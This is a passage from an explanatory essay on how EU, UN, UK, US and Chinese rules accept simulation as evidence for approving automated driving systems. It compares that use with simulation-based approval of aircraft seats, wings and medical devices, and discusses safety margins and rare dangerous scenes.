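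The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes the first exception to the limit, allowing unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the night crossing, a car at that speed needs to detect a pedestrian about 10 metres away, compared with 23 metres at 50 km/h. The amendment leaves the credibility rules for simulation unchanged.

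After approval, manufacturers must report serious incidents without delay and show every year that the car's record is consistent with its assessed safety. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU leaves uncertainties unresolved at approval and keeps adjusting the technology and the rules once cars are on the market, with the public as test subjects. The text of the regulation largely supports this reading. But the incident reports could also supply the new failures a team needs to measure its simulator's miss rate. An authority would only have to ask the manufacturer to recreate each reported incident in the simulator that supported the approval.

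### The UN's several kinds of test

The UN's approach combines several kinds of evidence, which regulators call pillars. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, lists audits, virtual tests, track tests and tests in real conditions. Simulation can cover many scenes, track tests physically check a few of them, and driving in traffic may reveal something nobody thought to simulate. An audit examines how the company manages safety.

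In June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules built on this approach. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that have an agreement to recognize one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. Regulation 185 was still a draft in December 2026, but the United Nations will treat it as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

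*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the legal blog Inside Global Tech, reports that an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case under Regulation 185, while a designated assessor does so under the global regulation. Neither the authority nor the assessor has a simple pass mark to apply. In session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explains that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods.

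*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document each simulator's scope, limitations and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. Its author, Elliot London, works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so stands to gain from the rules. The regulation sets no minimum fidelity but requires the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk. The duty to explain discrepancies could be stricter than the EU's request for correlation, because the manufacturer would have to explain even a single collision that the simulation missed.

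How strict the rules are in practice will depend on the assessors. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) lists a guidance document that UN experts submitted in November 2026 to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The same listing shows that Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Japan's concerns include the difficulty of reproducing such a system's behaviour and tracing the cause of an accident. End-to-end systems also make simulation harder to validate. If a car has a separate detector, a team can compare its output on real and synthetic images. Otherwise, the team has to rely much more on paired tests of the whole system.

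The UK and the European Commission want other vehicle rules to allow Regulation 185's approach to virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) records majority support at a workshop in May for using the regulation as the basis. A later report on GlobalAutoRegs lists what the participants still have to settle, including who is qualified to judge a simulation, how to define levels of credibility, and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. V&V 20 and NASA's standard are more useful for answering those questions than for deciding whether a car is safe.

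### Britain, the United States and China

British law already allows virtual testing in ordinary type approval, under conditions inherited from the EU and amended by *The Road Vehicles and Non-Road Mobile Machinery (Type-Approval) (Amendment and Transitional Provisions)* (2022). A manufacturer must validate its mathematical model against a physical test before using it for certain conventional requirements. Self-driving cars also come under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which lets the government authorize cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. The act sets its safety goal by comparison with "careful and competent human drivers" and leaves the details of the evidence to later rules.

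In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall later. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of those standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. The federal government does not approve driving software before sale, so there is no such approval for simulation to support. States can still restrict where a car operates, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

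NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and the proposed chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods. The consultation opened in July 2026, and comments are due by the end of July 2027. The global regulation could eventually lead to binding rules because, according to a Federal Register notice, countries that have signed the underlying agreement are supposed to start incorporating some or all of the regulation into their own law. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft regulation relied on a general assurance of safety rather than explicit performance figures.

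China helped draft the global regulation and is preparing mandatory standards based on it. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will set more detailed requirements for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It is not yet clear how much weight simulation will carry under these standards.

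| Rules | Evidence about the simulator | Physical tests | Who judges | Simulation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Handbook, including correlation with physical tests | Minimum set on track and road | Approval authority | No |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) and global regulation 26 | Scope, limits, errors and unexplained differences | Track and road | Approval authority or designated assessor | No |
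| UK, ordinary type approval | Agreement with a physical test | Needed to validate the model | Approval authority | For some conventional requirements |
| US, federal | No specific requirement | None specific to driving software | Manufacturer, with NHTSA acting afterwards | No federal approval of driving software |
| China | Standards in preparation | Standards in preparation | Standards in preparation | Not settled |

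Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. UL 4600, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. A developer that relies on simulation has to argue that its simulator is good enough, and an independent assessor checks the argument. An assessor using the standard can notice that an argument about dark coats is missing, but a company could follow the standard and still make a weak argument.

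ISO's standards deal more closely with the tests. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) explains how to evaluate scenarios, for instance by how often they occur and how critical they are, and how to turn them into test cases with defined inputs and expected results. This helps support the fourth premise of the safety claim, that the tests are suitably chosen. A well-chosen scenario can still give the wrong result in a poor simulator, a problem that ISO/PAS 34506 addresses.

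### Aircraft seats and wings

US aviation rules require an airliner seat to protect its occupant in two crash tests, one mainly downward and one mainly forward. In the forward test, engineers mount the seat on a sled with a dummy strapped in and decelerate it at a peak of at least 16 times gravity. The rules also allow "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat" instead. In practice, a manufacturer tests a baseline seat, checks its computer model against that test, and uses the model to show that a modified version also complies.

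Suppose the limit on a head injury score is 1,000. The baseline seat scores 700 on the sled, and the model predicts 650 for the same test, which is about 7% too low. If the model predicts 720 for a seat with a different armrest, correcting for that error gives about 775. The true score could be another 29% higher and still be below the limit, so the new seat would meet the limit even if the model were somewhat less accurate with the new armrest.

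The rules for the strength of airliner structures are similar. Manufacturers may rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable, and must otherwise test. The structure must also carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. In 2006, the Airbus A380's test wing broke at about 1.45 times that load. Airbus had expected it to hold, so its analysis was at least 3% too optimistic. The wing failed the test and Airbus had to strengthen it, but the error was small compared with the 50% margin.

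UN rules already allow simulation as proof of compliance for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Once a manufacturer has physically tested one vehicle, it may use simulation to show that other versions of the same type comply. The simulation covers the car's motion, which is the part of a driving simulator that V&V 20 suits best.

### Medical devices and V&V 40

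In 2018, ASME published V&V 40, a separate standard for simulations of medical devices. Under this standard, engineers first state the question they want to answer and the context of use, meaning exactly how they will use the simulation to answer it. They then judge the model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the verification and validation should be.

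For the night crossing, a team might use a simulator only to choose which 40 of 200 scenes to run on the track. A poor simulator would waste some track time but have limited influence on the safety decision. If the simulator were the team's only evidence that the car stops in fog, an error could kill someone, and no other test would reveal it. V&V 40 would require far stronger evidence for that use. The EU judges how critical a simulation is in much the same way, by combining the consequences for human safety with the influence of the simulated results.

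V&V 40 also includes an assessment of how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use, which V&V 20 leaves to engineers' judgment. Excellent daytime braking tests might still have little relevance to a pedestrian in fog.

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance that draws on V&V 40 for judging simulations in applications for medical devices. Typically, a manufacturer uses a simulation to calculate which size of a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, will suffer the highest stress. It then tests that size on a machine that reproduces several hundred million heartbeats. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms but not stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a learned scene generator.

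The closest medical parallel to a driving simulator is a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. In 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. The test runs in closed loop, in that a virtual patient eats, the controller gives insulin, and the patient's blood sugar responds. Developers can try a controller on 300 different virtual patients, but they still had to test the controllers on people afterward. A blood-sugar model also has far fewer inputs than a model of a city street.

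### What a driving system has in common with a seat

Regulators came to accept simulation in these fields partly because engineers understand the physics or physiology well enough to say where a model should work. Engineers understand a car's brakes and tyres this well, and its camera and headlights to a lesser extent, but not its neural network or the people around the car. For example, nobody can derive from equations whether a pedestrian will stop in the headlights or hurry across.

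Seats also fail in a few familiar ways. A leg buckles, a belt slips or the occupant's head hits something. Driving software can fail in many more ways, and developers keep finding new ones. In Waymo's recalls, one car misjudged its position relative to a school bus, others drove into closed freeway lanes, and another detected a flood and drove into it. Every part may have worked as designed, so a list of component failures would not have predicted these mistakes.

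Component tests are still useful because a team can test the brakes on a track, the camera in a laboratory and a separate detector on recorded images, then use simulation to study how they work together. Seat engineers do something similar with cushions and belts, but how a seat's parts behave limits what the assembled seat can do much more than a good camera and good brakes limit what a car's software will decide.

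Safety margins are the hardest of these conditions to carry over. Suppose a simulated detector finds the pedestrian at 46 metres, when the car needs only 23. That is a 100% margin, compared with 50% on a wing. It protects against a simulator that overstates the detection distance by 10 or even 20 metres, but not against one that shows the detector finding a pedestrian it would never find in reality. A margin works only if the team can establish a maximum for the simulator's error. Driving more slowly gives a more dependable margin because it shortens the stopping distance even if the simulator is wrong.

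Aircraft seats are also easier to approve by simulation because an approved seat stays the same until someone changes the design, and the manufacturer then has to show that the new version still complies. A robotaxi company may change its software every few weeks, and each update can change how closely the simulation matches reality.

### Dangers too rare to stage

Supporters of wider acceptance can point out that physical tests leave out the situations that matter most. Testers cannot safely have a real child run from behind a van in front of a car at 50 km/h. The EU's track tests already use a dummy instead, which must resemble a person to the car's sensors. These tests are therefore partly simulations too, and regulators accept them because they have some confidence that the dummy is realistic enough.

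If regulators refused to count simulated evidence, cars would first meet rare situations in traffic, which is the kind of public experiment Eriksson describes. Simulation also lets a company rerun thousands of dangerous scenes after every update, while an authority can't repeat its track tests every few weeks. A simulated collision can justify holding back a release even if the simulator is far from perfect, since engineers can investigate whether the fault is real.

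A scene too dangerous to stage is usually also too dangerous to use for validating a simulation. Engineers trust the seat model because they can crash a similar seat on a sled. For a child running into the road at night, they can compare simulation with reality only in milder or artificial versions, such as a dummy on a track or a virtual child added to a real car's camera images. The evidence for the simulator's credibility therefore comes from scenes that are easier to check than those the manufacturer wants to simulate.

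Approval would also give manufacturers a stronger reason to fix the faults the simulator shows. After those fixes, the current miss rate could be much higher than the figure in the handbook, even if that figure was accurate last year.

This objection rules out treating a simulated pass as equal to a physical one, but it doesn't apply to simulated failures. A regulator could require manufacturers to investigate every simulated collision, and give weight to simulated passes only where paired tests support them. For the remaining scenes, it could require lower speeds or a narrower operational design domain.
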